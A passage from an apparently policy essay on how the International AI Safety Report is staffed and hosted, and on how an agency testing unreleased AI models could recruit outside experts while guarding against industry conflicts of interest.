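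The 2026 edition had a secretariat of 14 named people, nine at the UK institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. More than 30 people wrote the content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list them as independent or as working at universities, research institutes and nonprofits, and list none at a leading AI developer. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft, which let the writing team draw on their knowledge, but the team decided which comments to use.

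The secretariat still had some influence because it helped choose the writers. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, it recruited them and advised Bengio on the mix, though he had the final decision. It also organised the panel of experts whom governments nominated.

Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home for it. A year later the secretariat was still at the UK institute, according to the office of the chair of the International AI Safety Report. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues had suggested three possible hosts: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. They thought the network's future was uncertain, the OECD was somewhat exclusive and the Council was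 weakly funded.

Pouget and colleagues also criticised the original process. Britain had written the procedures alone, most of the participating countries were rich, and the writers could not use classified or proprietary data. They doubted that one body could be quick and scientifically independent while also involving governments closely enough to win their support. They therefore recommended two reports, one from the UN with deep government involvement and one led by independent scientists. They suggested that the two might share experts or staff. Sharing them would help if qualified people are scarce, but both reports could then repeat the same mistake.

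The arrangement is harder to use for testing than for summarising published papers, which can be done from a university office. Someone examining an unreleased model needs clearance and may learn secrets that competitors would pay for, and any conflict of interest remains even if she is called a consultant. Adan and colleagues similarly worried that fuller membership for companies might let industry capture the network of institutes, or appear to, so they suggested admitting companies only as observers in particular working groups.

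Outside experts do offer flexibility. From a pool of 60 approved people, an agency could exclude 20 with ties to a given company or its home country and still have enough for ten teams of four. It could recheck each person for conflicts of interest before every test, and pay company-level fees for 30 days without paying a company-level salary all year.

The core staff must still be able to choose the visiting experts and recognise weak work, or those experts will in effect run the inspections. An office of 15 probably needs three or four people who could do the tests themselves. Because the body can recruit most of its other testers for one job at a time, these posts should have the best pay and the strictest rules, including a paid waiting period when their holders leave.
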